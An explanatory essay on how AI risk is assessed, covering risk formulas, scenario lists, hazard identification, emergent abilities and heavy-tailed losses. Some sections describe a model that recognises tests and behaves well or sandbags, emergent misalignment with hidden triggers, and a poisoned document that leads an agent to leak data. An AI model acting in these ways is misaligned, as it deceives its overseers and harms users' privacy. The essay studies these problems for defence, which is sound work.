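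Keeping the analysis secret doesn't solve the problem. In another example from the same paper, an attacker can carry out plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. The defender can spend the whole budget on one target, cutting deaths there to 100,000, or split it, cutting deaths to 200,000 at either target. The best defence depends on whether the attacker can find out in advance if plan B will work.

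| Defence | Expected deaths if the attacker can't test B | Expected deaths if the attacker can test B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole budget on B | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Budget split between A and B | 120,000 | 144,000 |

An attacker who can't test B will choose it, so the defender should defend against B. An attacker who can test B will switch to A in the 40% of cases where B would fail, so splitting the budget is better. The defender's estimate that B is twice as likely to succeed is correct in both cases, but it isn't enough to choose a defence.

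Developers of AI models can face the same choice. Suppose people try to misuse a model 1,000 times a month, 900 times by lying about the purpose of a request and 100 times by hiding instructions in documents. Both methods work 10% of the time, so 100 attempts succeed. The developer can reduce the success rate for lies to 1%, or reduce both rates to 4%. If the attackers don't change their behaviour, concentrating on lies leaves 19 successes and dividing the effort leaves 40. But if they all switch to whichever method works better, concentrating on lies leaves 100 successes, as many as before, while dividing the effort still leaves 40.

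Cox proposes instead that the defender first predict the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then pick the defence with the best result given that response. If the defender doesn't know what the attacker knows, Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence with the least bad worst case. By that test the developer should divide the effort, because the worst case is then 40 successes instead of 100.

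Attackers' ability to respond can also help the defender, because attackers, unlike earthquakes, can be deterred. In the example of the two plans, 28% of the time an attacker who could test both would find that neither worked, and wouldn't attack. A company that convincingly shows how well it has protected its model might also discourage some people from trying.

Ezell, who defends the product, replied that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that small invented examples don't show that other methods would work on real problems. Brown and Cox answered that analysts can't consider information they don't have, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. They are right about the logic, but an invented example doesn't show how often multiplying the factors leads to bad advice in practice. They also cite research in which experts' forecasts of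 political events were slightly worse than random guesses, which is a reason to distrust the numbers going into any formula.

The National Research Council took a position between the two. It found threat, vulnerability and consequence suitable for breaking down a risk and organising information. But it found that none of the department's methods, except those for natural disasters, were good enough yet to support decisions, because nobody had tested their validity and reliability.

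For AI, the objection is strongest for deliberate misuse, but it would also apply to a model that behaves well only when it detects a monitor. Ordinary errors are different because they don't adapt to safeguards. For example, if a model misreads an unfamiliar unit in a laboratory result, hiring a pharmacist at the hospital won't make the model cause overdoses in some other way.

### Scores that only rank

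Multiplying the factors also assumes that each is measured on a scale with equal steps and an absolute zero, as Quality Digest explains. Celsius has an arbitrary zero, so 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10. Many risk assessments use scores from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10, which show only that one item ranks above another.

Multiplying factors can mislead, as it does in FMEA's risk priority number, the product of scores for severity, probability and detection. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) examined its use by two hospital teams studying how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics, and concluded that the multiplication was invalid. A fairly minor but frequent failure (3 × 8 × 8) and a severe but less frequent one (8 × 3 × 8) can both score 192, yet raising severity by one point adds 64 to the first score and 24 to the second. Only 120 of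 the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur as scores, and none of them lies between 900 and 1,000.

Scores for AI models can mislead in the same way. Suppose reviewers score two models for hazard and exposure, and each extra point stands for a tenfold increase. One model scores 5 and 1, the other 3 and 2. The products are 5 and 6, so the second model looks riskier, but the first is ten times as risky. The reviewers should add these scores, because each score is a logarithm, and adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying the quantities. The vulnerability ratings from the survey by Saeri and colleagues are harder to combine, since nobody defined how much worse "extremely vulnerable" is than "moderately vulnerable".

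Shebl and colleagues found 22 relevant reports in the hospitals' incident database, but the hospital teams had anticipated the types of failure in only 13 of them. Seven of the other nine involved missed doses. The teams' probability scores also had little relation to how often staff reported each failure. Incident databases are incomplete, so this comparison can't prove that the scores were wrong, but it gives no reason to trust them.

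The car industry has moved away from the risk priority number. According to Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number*, a joint American and German handbook replaced it in April 2019 with a table that assigns each combination of scores a high, medium or low priority. The table gives severity the most weight. Komatina, Marinković and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing PFMEA Decision-Making*, compared the two methods at a factory that sews leather car upholstery, and found a medium-priority failure with a higher risk priority number than a high-priority one. They still used the old number to decide the order of repairs, because the table doesn't rank failures with the same priority.

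A rough estimate in real units is usually better than an exact-looking score. A range such as "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 tasks" is imprecise, but an analyst can multiply it by a cost and see how much the uncertainty matters.

### Dividing by an ability to cope of zero

Hendrycks and Mazeika use the divided formula to argue that existential risks differ in kind from other risks. They call the risk of an existential catastrophe "limitlessly great" because the catastrophe would be permanent. Hendrycks's textbook calls it "astronomically large or infinite".

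Dividing by zero is undefined, but the risk grows without limit as the ability to cope approaches zero. Even if the risk is treated as infinite, the formula is useless for choosing between measures. Suppose one measure would reduce the chance of human extinction from 1% to 0.1%, and another from 1% to 0.9%. The risk is infinite before and after both, so the formula can't show that the first measure is better. It also can't distinguish a 1 in 100 chance of extinction by AI from a 1 in 100 million chance of extinction by an asteroid.

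Instead of ranking measures this way, Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend adding "nines of reliability", each of which makes a catastrophe ten times less likely. If the yearly chance is constant, each nine also makes civilisation's expected lifetime ten times longer. The textbook suggests a goal of less than a 0.01% chance of existential catastrophe per century. That goal makes sense only if a smaller chance means a smaller risk, which isn't the case when the risk comes out infinite.

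The ability to cope could instead enter the formula as a multiplier, the share of the damage from which people can't recover. The share might be 0.05 for a water supply that operators can restart by hand, and it is 1 for extinction. The risk then stays finite if the damage has a finite value, and the first measure leaves a tenth of the original risk while the second leaves nine-tenths. People would still have to decide how bad extinction is compared with smaller disasters, but they can see that one way of preventing extinction works better than another without settling that question.

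### The formula as a prompt

Hendrycks and Mazeika avoid most of these objections by calling the equation notional and saying that its multiplication sign only indicates interaction. The formula doesn't need independent factors or exact units if people use it as a reminder to look for different kinds of safety measure. We can see without multiplying anything that a driver who slows down, chooses safer roads and wears a seatbelt is safer than one who only slows down.

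Swords applies the formula this way to AI's effect on British jobs. The government probably can't stop AI models from improving, and restricting their use at work might make British companies less competitive. The remaining option is to make society less vulnerable, and Swords suggests that tax incentives could help. Readers can dispute each step, but the argument doesn't depend on numbers.

If the multiplication sign only indicates that the factors interact, the formula still works for listing measures. But it no longer supports two other conclusions drawn from it, that an existential risk is infinite and that a zero in one factor removes the risk, because both depend on the arithmetic. Even the claim that lowering one factor lowers the risk holds only if the others stay the same, and they may not if attackers change methods or a water company dismisses its operators.

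However, the multiplication is exact for a single chain of events in which each factor is the chance of one step given the steps before it. At the clinic that prescribed blood thinners, for example, halving either the model's error rate or the share of overdoses that cause bleeding would halve the injuries if the other rates stayed the same.

### A list of scenarios

Engineers have another definition of risk, which doesn't reduce it to a product. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, begin with a notional equation of their own, risk = hazard / safeguards. The ocean is a hazard, crossing it in a rowing boat is very risky, and crossing it in a large liner is much less so. They don't try to calculate with this equation. For that they ask what can happen, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. Each set of answers is a triplet of a scenario (s),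 its probability (p) and its damage (x), and the risk is the whole set:

Risk = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

A company that gives an AI agent access to its files might draw up a list like this for the coming year, assuming that at most one of the events happens.

| Scenario | Probability | Loss | Chance of losing at least this much |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes a file and staff restore it | 20% | $1,000 | 26% |
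| The agent deletes the live database | 5% | $100,000 | 6% |
| The agent leaks customer records | 1% | $5 million | 1% |

Multiplying each probability by its loss and adding the results gives an expected loss of $55,200. The company does not lose that amount in any of these scenarios, and there is a 74% chance that it will lose nothing. About nine-tenths of the figure comes from the leak. Kaplan and Garrick object to describing risk as "probability times consequence", because a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance can have the same product. They prefer "probability and consequence". The last column of the table gives the points for what they call a risk curve, which shows both kinds of event. Paté-Cornell (2025) still describes risk similarly, as a probability distribution of outcomes.

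A list also avoids some of the product's other problems. Kaplan and Garrick require the scenarios to be mutually exclusive, so a deletion with a false report gets its own line. Hazard and exposure can rise together within a line without anyone averaging them separately. An existential catastrophe can have a line with a probability that measures can reduce, and the list doesn't have to include an infinite number. Kaplan and Garrick also suggest a line for "other" scenarios nobody has thought of, though someone still has to estimate its probability.

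Making the list takes more work than using the formula, and it doesn't provide the numbers. In *Beyond the Triplet*, Troxell, Pinkowitz and Paglioni (2026) object that the list assumes people can reliably identify and measure the consequences, which is doubtful for AI. They also want risk assessments to include things that are hard to quantify, such as whether the people affected had any say. A company could add who bears each loss to its list, but it might not know all the ways its agent could harm people.

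The formula can help to fill in the list. For the leak, the company could estimate how often someone misleads the agent, how often the agent can then open customer records and how much a leak would cost. Multiplying the first two estimates gives the probability of a leak, and the third is the loss. Encrypting the records might reduce the loss without changing the probability, while narrower permissions would reduce the probability.

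Kaplan and Garrick describe a risk analysis as an attempt to foresee what will happen if people take a particular course of action. The company should therefore make a separate list for each defence it is considering, and estimate how attackers would respond to that defence. Changing only one permission may change many lines of the list.

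## Finding hazards that appear as models grow

A company can estimate the chance that its AI agent will delete a database only if somebody has thought of that danger. The risk formula and a list of scenarios both start from hazards already identified. Engineers identify hazards by studying past accidents, examining a design part by part and asking structured questions about it. Each of these methods misses more hazards when the system is a new general-purpose model.

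### How engineers list hazards

Public incident databases are the closest thing AI has to an accident record. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that many of these databases depend on voluntary reports, so they may contain the incidents that attracted the most attention and leave out more likely or more harmful ones. A new model may also have abilities that no earlier model had, and no accidents have involved those abilities yet.

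Engineers who examine a design rely on knowing what each part does. Someone who applies FMEA to a hoist knows how bearings wear out and what happens when they do. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that nobody can easily break a modern neural network into parts like this, so analysts can't combine the parts' failure rates. FMEA remains useful for the ordinary software around a model, such as its permission system.

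Structured questioning depends less on knowing a system's parts. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team picks a feature of a process, such as the flow through a pipe, and considers what would happen if there were none of it, more of it or less of it. A team can ask the same questions about an AI assistant that searches a company's files. The assistant might invent an answer if it finds no relevant file, or reveal a confidential file if it opens more than it needs. Other teams work through "what if" questions, or start from a harmful event and map its possible causes on a fishbone diagram.

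But a HAZOP team looks for departures from what the designers intended, such as the intended flow through a pipe. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, so the team has to pick a few. The team also can't ask about something that none of its members can imagine. Even for a task as familiar as giving antibiotics, the two hospital teams that used FMEA failed to anticipate many of the reported incidents. Published lists of AI risks can remind a team of hazards it might overlook, but Ziosi and colleagues cite a warning that such lists may look complete when they aren't.

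### Five classes of hazard

In an appendix to the 2021 agenda, Hendrycks and colleagues sort hazards into five classes.

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Known unknowns | Hazards that people have identified but don't fully understand | A model gives some help with chemical weapons, but nobody knows whether it is enough to build one |
| Unknown unknowns | Hazards that nobody has identified | None that anyone can name in advance |
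| Emergence | Hazards that form as a system grows or its parts combine, and that smaller versions don't have | A large model can break into computers, although smaller ones could not |
| Long tails | Unusual or extreme events | The Flash Crash of 2010 |
| Adversaries and deception | People, systems or forces that attack, subvert or deceive | An email with hidden instructions for an AI assistant |

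Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the classes overlap. Their example is the 1987 stock market crash, a long-tail event that was a known unknown to the few people who saw it coming and an unknown unknown to almost everybody else. Some overlap is unavoidable, because "known" and "unknown" describe what people have noticed, while the other classes describe where a hazard comes from.

A new hazard that emerges in a larger model is an unknown unknown. Once somebody detects it, it can become a known unknown that researchers can begin to measure, even if it remains just as dangerous.

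Wisakanto and colleagues add "unknown knowns", risks that people understand in principle but that an assessment overlooks. Sycophancy in the GPT-4o update is close to an unknown known, since OpenAI's staff had discussed it but had no test for it in the release process.

### Abrupt gains and the choice of metric

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether abilities emerge without warning. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and collected dozens of examples. GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic until it reached 13 billion parameters (the learned numbers inside a model), and then improved sharply.

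Another example was a test of whether models understand words in context. GPT-3 did no better than guessing even with 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause. Google's PaLM later did better than guessing with 540 billion parameters and no major change of design. Anyone extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted that PaLM would fail too.

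In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued instead, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that models improve smoothly and that an all-or-nothing score makes the improvement look sudden. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the other digits, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵.

| Chance that each digit is right | Chance that all five are right | Average number of wrong digits |
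|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | 4 |
| 40% | 1% | 3 |
| 60% | 8% | 2 |
| 80% | 33% | 1 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 |

The number of wrong digits falls steadily, but the share of perfect answers barely rises until the model is quite good. The weakest model would probably score zero on a test of only 100 sums, which looks like a complete lack of ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3's arithmetic. The jumps disappeared when they counted errors within each answer, and with more test questions they could see that even the small models did better than chance. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives credit for a partly right answer.

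For a hazard analyst, however, the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. Suppose an attack on a computer network takes ten steps and fails if any step fails. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 60% to 90%, its chance of completing the attack rises from 0.6% to 35%. The danger has jumped, although the model's skill at each step improved smoothly. The practical lesson from Schaeffer and colleagues is that measuring each step separately gives a developer a better chance of predicting the jump.

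Later research found jumps that remain under a better metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked performance on multiple-choice exams as models' pretraining loss fell. Performance began to improve only below a certain loss, even when the score was the probability the model assigned to the right answer.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that chance plays a large part in whether a model learns a skill. They trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random starting conditions, and on an addition task the models split into those that had learned the skill and those that had not. They also reset the last layer of two Qwen language models in 80 different ways and retrained each version on text that included some exam questions. All versions of the larger model learned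 to answer in the required format, but versions of the smaller model formed two groups, one of which never did. The split remained when performance was measured with continuous metrics.

The share of models that learned the addition skill rose gradually with size, even though a single series of models could show a sudden jump. Developers can't afford to train their largest models many times to measure that share. If a fifth of training runs at some size would produce a dangerous skill, a developer who trains one model has an 80% chance of getting one without it, and could wrongly conclude that models of that size are safe.

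Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined the internals of small models during training. Abilities such as continuing a repeated sequence appeared abruptly and at unpredictable times, though earlier on average in larger models. Each ability appeared when the model learned which earlier words to use to predict the next one. When the researchers copied those patterns into a version saved shortly before the ability appeared, it recovered most of the missing performance. A model that fails a test may therefore need only a small change to pass it.

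Schaeffer and colleagues were probably right about many of the published jumps, but these results are evidence against the idea that better metrics would remove them all. The evidence on chance comes from small models, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, so it is less clear how much luck affects a leading model.

### Forecasting an ability

A developer would like to know about a dangerous ability before training ends. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39%). On others it fell, fluctuated, showed no trend or jumped. Small changes in method also affected the results. One common-sense test showed an erratic trend in one study and a clean one in another, although the studies shared several collections of training text.

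Forecasts have improved since then. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts other models' accuracy from their earlier results. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard formula. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review, reports that pretraining loss tracks ability well if developers keep the training data the same. A low average error is less reassuring for safety than for product planning, because the forecast might still be far off on a dangerous task.

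The most precise forecasts use knowledge of how an ability works. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small models with identical settings and watched for a component that attends to the preceding word, a building block of induction (the ability to continue a repeated pattern). The time at which this component formed almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models acquired induction. It typically gave 975 training steps of warning before induction appeared, about 15% of the training run.

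Howe also tried to make the method fail. In an artificial language where the component was useful for another reason, the method raised a false alarm in all ten models that Howe had prevented from learning induction. A stricter rule that also checked for other parts of the mechanism raised no false alarms. The method works in small models, for named abilities with known building blocks. Nobody has a comparable list of building blocks for designing a weapon or deceiving a supervisor.

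If researchers know the loss at which a class of ability tends to appear, they can forecast roughly when to expect it. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that knowing these thresholds could also turn unknown unknowns into known unknowns. This seems too hopeful, because to find the threshold for an ability, researchers need to have named it and tested some model for it, so it is already a known unknown.

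### Surprises with other causes

People also call abilities "emergent" when they mean only that nobody trained the model for them. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) distinguishes this from the claim that an ability improves sharply with scale, and notes that both claims assume the model isn't relying on memorised answers or other shortcuts. For someone trying to find hazards, it also matters whether the ability itself is new or an existing ability is being used in a new way.

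| Surprise | Example | What might have revealed it earlier |
|---|---|---|
| A larger model gains an ability | Arithmetic in GPT-3 | Forecasts from smaller models |
| Users discover an ability the model already had | Better pictures after adding "generated by Unreal Engine" to a request | More varied testing |
| Somebody finds a new use for a known ability | Designing nerve agents with a system that predicts toxicity | Asking who else might want the ability |
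| Training on one task changes conduct elsewhere | Hostile answers after training on insecure code | Testing unrelated behaviour after each change |

The system that proposed nerve agents had not become more capable. Its makers already knew it could predict toxicity, so a better forecast of its abilities would not have warned them. They needed to consider what someone with different aims could do with it.

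The case of insecure code concerns what a model tends to do. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write code with security flaws, and the models began to misbehave in ways unrelated to code. According to Nature Asia's *人工知能* (2026), a Japanese summary of the study, the altered GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions. Some of those answers recommended that AI enslave humanity. The original model gave no misaligned answers to the same questions. Because the researchers selected the questions, the 20% doesn't show how often ordinary users would get such answers.

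The effect depends on more than the code itself. *Emergent Misalignment*, the 2025 paper that first described it, reports that it did not occur when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. In another experiment, models that learned to write insecure code only after a particular trigger misbehaved only when the trigger was present, so a tester who did not know the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

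Other researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises this work and notes that the effect appears in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma model families. It also notes that an affected model may still refuse directly harmful requests, so a test made up only of such requests could miss the problem.

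Early signs suggest that testers could predict where the misbehaviour will show. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the misbehaviour was broad but uneven across questions, and that a model's internal activity before the narrow training helped to predict its later scores on individual questions. But they knew which effect they were looking for. The researchers who discovered the effect had not expected it, and a list of hazards based on the purpose of the training, which was to write code, would probably not have included it.

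### Tests against preset thresholds

Leading AI companies mostly look for severe hazards by testing for them. A company names a dangerous ability, such as helping people make biological weapons, decides what level of that ability would require stronger safeguards, and tests whether its models reach that level. Ziosi and colleagues find that many companies' frameworks concentrate on weapons, AI that can do AI research, and a few tendencies such as undermining safeguards.

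These capability thresholds commit a company to a response in advance, which makes the response harder to argue away once a profitable model exists. But they measure only part of the risk, because they leave out how likely anyone is to be harmed. British nuclear regulators, by contrast, treat an annual risk of death from a plant above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. The same model could pose very different risks in a chat window and in an agent with internet access, and Ziosi and colleagues find that company frameworks pay less systematic attention to such differences.

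Some companies also judge a model by how much risk it adds compared with an earlier model or a competitor's. If each new model is 10% riskier than the last, each increase looks small, but after ten models the risk is 2.6 times the original level.

The main weakness of using tests to find hazards is that a test can reveal only the ability it measures. A company that tests whether its model can help with biological weapons will not learn from the results that the model is unusually good at blackmail. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues recommended that large research groups use a growing set of tests to scan their models for many abilities that nobody had yet observed. This would widen the search, although someone would still have to think of each test.

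Even for a named ability, a test gives only a lower bound. A model that succeeds has the ability, but one that fails may have been given the wrong instructions or too few tools. Wisakanto and colleagues expect testers to fail to bring out a model's full abilities more often than not. A developer can reduce this error by letting skilled testers train the model further on the task, but an outsider may still find a better method after release.

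### Models that recognise a test

A failure is even harder to interpret if the model can tell that it is being tested. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an early case from research on digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves and evolve. Some evolved to detect when a researcher was monitoring them and "play dead" until the monitoring ended. This behavior evolved because the organisms that passed the check survived, not because anyone had designed them to deceive.

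Wisakanto and colleagues report that human testers increasingly struggle with models that can detect a test and adapt to it. Such a model could hide a bad tendency by behaving well, or hide an ability by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in them. Testers would see misbehaviour in only 0.1% of runs. In 1,000 runs, they would have a 37% chance of seeing none, whereas without test recognition they would almost certainly see several cases. Running more tests of the same kind would make them more likely to see a case, but the measured rate would still be ten times too low.

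More realistic tests would reduce the error caused by models recognising tests. Checking records of ordinary use would also reduce it, because a model is less likely to mistake ordinary use for a test. Researchers can also inspect a model's internal activity for signs that it has recognised a test. These methods aren't needed for a hazard that comes from a known ability and a careless user, so test recognition is a better reason to distrust results that show no harmful tendencies than to stop testing.

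### Tracing one hazard by system aspect

Open-ended methods, such as STPA, begin without a fixed list of tests. Wisakanto and colleagues start from the properties of the AI system and adapt probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear and space engineers use to estimate how a series of events could lead to an accident.

An assessor works through four kinds of "aspect": what the system can do, what it knows, what it can reach or use, and which parts of life it affects. Each kind is divided into narrower aspects, which contain groups of hazards and individual examples. The assessor starts from these examples and has to add others that suit the system.

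Wisakanto and colleagues trace one hazard from beginning to end. It concerns an AI agent that looks up information in a store of documents.

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Source aspect | The agent can add outside documents to its store |
| First hazard | An attacker supplies a document with false information or hidden instructions |
| Intermediate step | The agent processes the document and adds it to the store |
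| Spread | The agent retrieves the document during a routine query and acts on it |
| Final hazard | The agent sends sensitive data to an unauthorised person |
| Affected domain | People's privacy and security |

The assessor can follow this path forwards from the ability to add documents, or backwards from the breach of privacy. Working backwards might also reveal other routes to the same harm, such as an employee asking the agent for a colleague's records.

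The framework includes three exercises for finding less obvious paths. In bottleneck analysis, the assessor imagines one aspect at its highest plausible level while the others stay the same. If this agent added every document it came across, an attacker could publish one on a website instead of sending it. Another exercise separates harm through incompetence from harm through competence. The agent here is bad at recognising a planted instruction but good at carrying it out, and making it more capable could improve either ability.

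In the last exercise, the assessor considers aspects in pairs. Adding outside documents is much less dangerous if the agent can't send anything out, and sending email is less dangerous if the agent reads only trusted text, because the leak comes from combining the two. An assessor with 50 aspects would have 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three to consider, so Wisakanto and colleagues recommend examining larger groups selectively.

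The assessor then estimates likelihood and severity in broad bands, often a factor of ten wide. For the poisoned document, suppose the chance that an attacker gets one into the store this year is between 10% and 100%, the chance that the agent then acts on it is between 1% and 10%, and the chance that its permissions allow a leak is between 10% and 100%. Multiplying the low figures gives 1 in 10,000, and multiplying the high ones gives 1 in 10. This range is too wide for a fine comparison between two risks, but the estimates show where better information would help. For example, the company could check in an afternoon whether the agent's permissions allow a leak.

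Wisakanto and colleagues choose breadth over precision, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question". This is sensible when the greatest danger is missing a hazard. But their example doesn't show that the method finds new hazards, because they took the poisoned document from an existing catalogue of failures, and it closely resembles the EchoLeak attack on Copilot. A better trial would give the method to a team that had never heard of such attacks and compare the hazards they list with those from ordinary brainstorming.

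### When to stop looking

Analysts can make the headings of a hazard list complete, since any harm from an AI system has to begin with something the system can do, know or reach. But they can't list every hazard under those headings, because people will use a model in ways its developer has not imagined and connect it to software that doesn't exist yet. Tests also can't prove that a model lacks an ability. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that listing every way AI could cause harm is impossible, and there is no good reason to think that a more capable analyst, human or AI, could do it.

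An analyst therefore needs a reason to stop searching other than having finished. Analysts often stop when the budget runs out, but that gives no information about the remaining danger. Stopping when the model has passed every preset test is defensible only for the hazards those tests cover.

A comparison of independent lists gives better evidence. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next, and the same arithmetic works for hazards:

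Estimated total = hazards on list A × hazards on list B / hazards on both

If one team lists 40 hazards, another lists 30 and 24 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 50. The teams have found 46 between them, so about four are missing. If only 10 appear on both, the estimated total is 120 and the teams have found half.

The estimate is usually too low, because both teams find the obvious hazards and miss the obscure ones. Two teams that ask the same language model for ideas may miss even more of the same hazards. Little overlap is therefore good evidence that the search should continue, but even a large one is only weak evidence that it can stop.

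Hendrycks and colleagues suggested a similar check, in which people hide hazardous functions in a model and test whether detection methods can find them. If searchers find only six of ten planted functions, they have probably missed real ones too. Finding all ten is less informative, because people can plant only the kinds of hazard they have thought of.

The most defensible rule is to stop searching for hazards when the search is thorough enough for a particular decision, and to resume it for later decisions. An analyst could approve a trial with 1,000 customers once separate teams, using different methods, no longer find new severe hazards and can detect most planted ones. The trial should be small and easy enough to reverse that a missed hazard would do limited damage. Giving the same model to 100 million people, or letting it control a power station, would require a longer search because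 a missed hazard would do more damage. Publishing the model for anyone to download would require the longest search because the developer couldn't withdraw it.

The search for hazards has to begin again when the system changes. A larger model needs a new list of hazards, and so does an old model with new training, as the experiments with insecure code show. New permissions can matter as much as new abilities. An agent that could safely read strangers' documents may need a new assessment once it can also send email.

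## Rare, extreme and unforeseen events

Even a thorough search can miss a hazard, and a known hazard can do far more damage than any accident on record. Risk analysts have several terms for these problems, and people often use them interchangeably.

### Four terms and one crash

A tail event is a rare event with very large consequences. The name comes from the thin end, or tail, of a graph showing how often events of each size occur. In a heavy-tailed distribution, a few very large values make up much of the total. Book sales follow this pattern because, as Hendrycks notes, most books sell a handful of copies and a few sell millions. Human heights don't, because nobody is tall enough to account for much of the total.

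A black swan is a tail event that was also an unknown unknown, meaning that the people concerned had not identified the hazard. Europeans used the phrase for something impossible until 1697, when Dutch explorers found black swans in Australia.

The stock market crash of 19 October 1987 shows how the terms differ. The Dow Jones index of American shares fell by 22.6% in one day, almost twice its fall on the worst day of 1929. This was clearly a tail event, since the index moved by about 1% on a typical day. If its movements had followed a normal distribution (the bell curve that fits heights), such a fall would not be expected in the lifetime of the universe.

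The crash is much less surprising under a heavy-tailed distribution. If the market falls by more than 5% in a day once every five years, and the frequency of larger falls is inversely proportional to the cube of their size, a fall of at least 22.6% would happen about once every 460 years. Such a fall is still rare, but an investor could reasonably plan for it.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the crash as an unknown unknown to most people, which is right only if "the crash" means a fall of that size and speed. Investors knew that markets could crash because they had heard of 1929. Fewer had thought about portfolio insurance, a strategy in which large funds sold automatically as prices fell, which pushed prices down further and triggered more selling.

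| Event | Tail event? | Had the people concerned identified the hazard? | Black swan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A very strong earthquake in California | Yes | Yes, although nobody knows the date | No |
| The 1987 crash, for an investor who had bet on it | Yes | Yes | No |
| The 1987 crash, for most investors | Yes | Not at that size and speed | Yes |
| An unexpected software bug that does little damage | No | No | No |

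Hendrycks's textbook uses a looser definition, under which a black swan need only surprise most people. It therefore counts COVID-19 as one, although epidemiologists had warned governments for years. The choice of definition affects what a government should do, because listening to experts helps only with hazards that at least a few of them have already identified.

### Why past averages can be too low

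The Pareto distribution is the simplest heavy-tailed distribution. If the smallest harm is m, then for any larger harm x:

Chance that an event does more than x harm = (m / x)^α

The tail exponent, α, determines how quickly large events become rare. With an exponent of 2, events more than ten times a given size are a hundred times as rare. With an exponent of 1.1, they are only about 13 times as rare. When α is above 1, the largest fraction q of events accounts for this share of the expected harm:

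Share = q^(1 − 1/α)

| Tail exponent | Share from the largest 10% of events | Share from the largest 1% | Share from the largest 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 81% | 66% | 53% |
| 1.5 | 46% | 22% | 10% |
| 2 | 32% | 10% | 3% |

Exponents close to 1 occur in ordinary life. Hendrycks reports that the most successful 1% of musicians earn about 77% of all artists' revenue, which corresponds to an exponent of about 1.06.

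This misleads analysts. Suppose that AI incidents cost at least $1,000 each and their costs follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.1, which makes the true average $11,000. A company estimates its risk from the average of 100 recorded incidents. More than half of the expected harm comes from the largest 0.1% of incidents, which cost over about $530,000 each, and there is a 90% chance that the company's records include none of them. If so, the recorded average will typically be about $5,100, less than half the true figure.

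With an exponent of 2, the true average would be $2,000, and records without any of the largest 0.1% would average about $1,940. Averaging past records therefore works well for one kind of harm but fails badly for another. Collecting more records helps, but slowly, and the record that corrects the estimate may be of a disaster.

At an exponent of 1 or below, the average loss is infinite. With an exponent of exactly 1, events ten times as large are ten times as rare, so incidents costing $1,000 to $10,000 add as much to the expected harm as those costing $10,000 to $100,000, and the same is true of every tenfold range above that. Real losses are limited by how much there is to lose, but the average then depends heavily on that limit, and an analyst can't tell from past incidents which limit to use. With an exponent of 0.7, a limit of $1 billion gives an average loss of about $210,000, and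 a limit of $1 trillion gives about $1.7 million.

### Whether AI harms are heavy-tailed

Hendrycks argues only that AI could have a long tail, and does not estimate an exponent. The closest measurements come from computer security. In 2010 Thomas Maillart and Didier Sornette estimated a tail exponent of about 0.7 for the number of people whose personal data was lost in a breach. Benjamin Edwards, Steven Hofmeyr and Stephanie Forrest later found that a log-normal distribution described breach sizes well. That distribution is also heavy-tailed, but unlike a power law with an exponent of 0.7, it has a finite average. Both results imply that a few breaches account for much of the total, but they differ on how extreme the largest could be. Both studies counted records, and a breach of a million passwords doesn't necessarily do ten times as much damage as a breach of 100,000.

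AI systems have some features that tend to produce heavy tails. Many people use copies of the same model, so one flaw can affect all of them at once, as when OpenAI's sycophantic update went out to a service with 500 million weekly users. Automated systems can also react to one another, as they did in the Flash Crash of 2010. Most chatbot errors, however, affect only one conversation.

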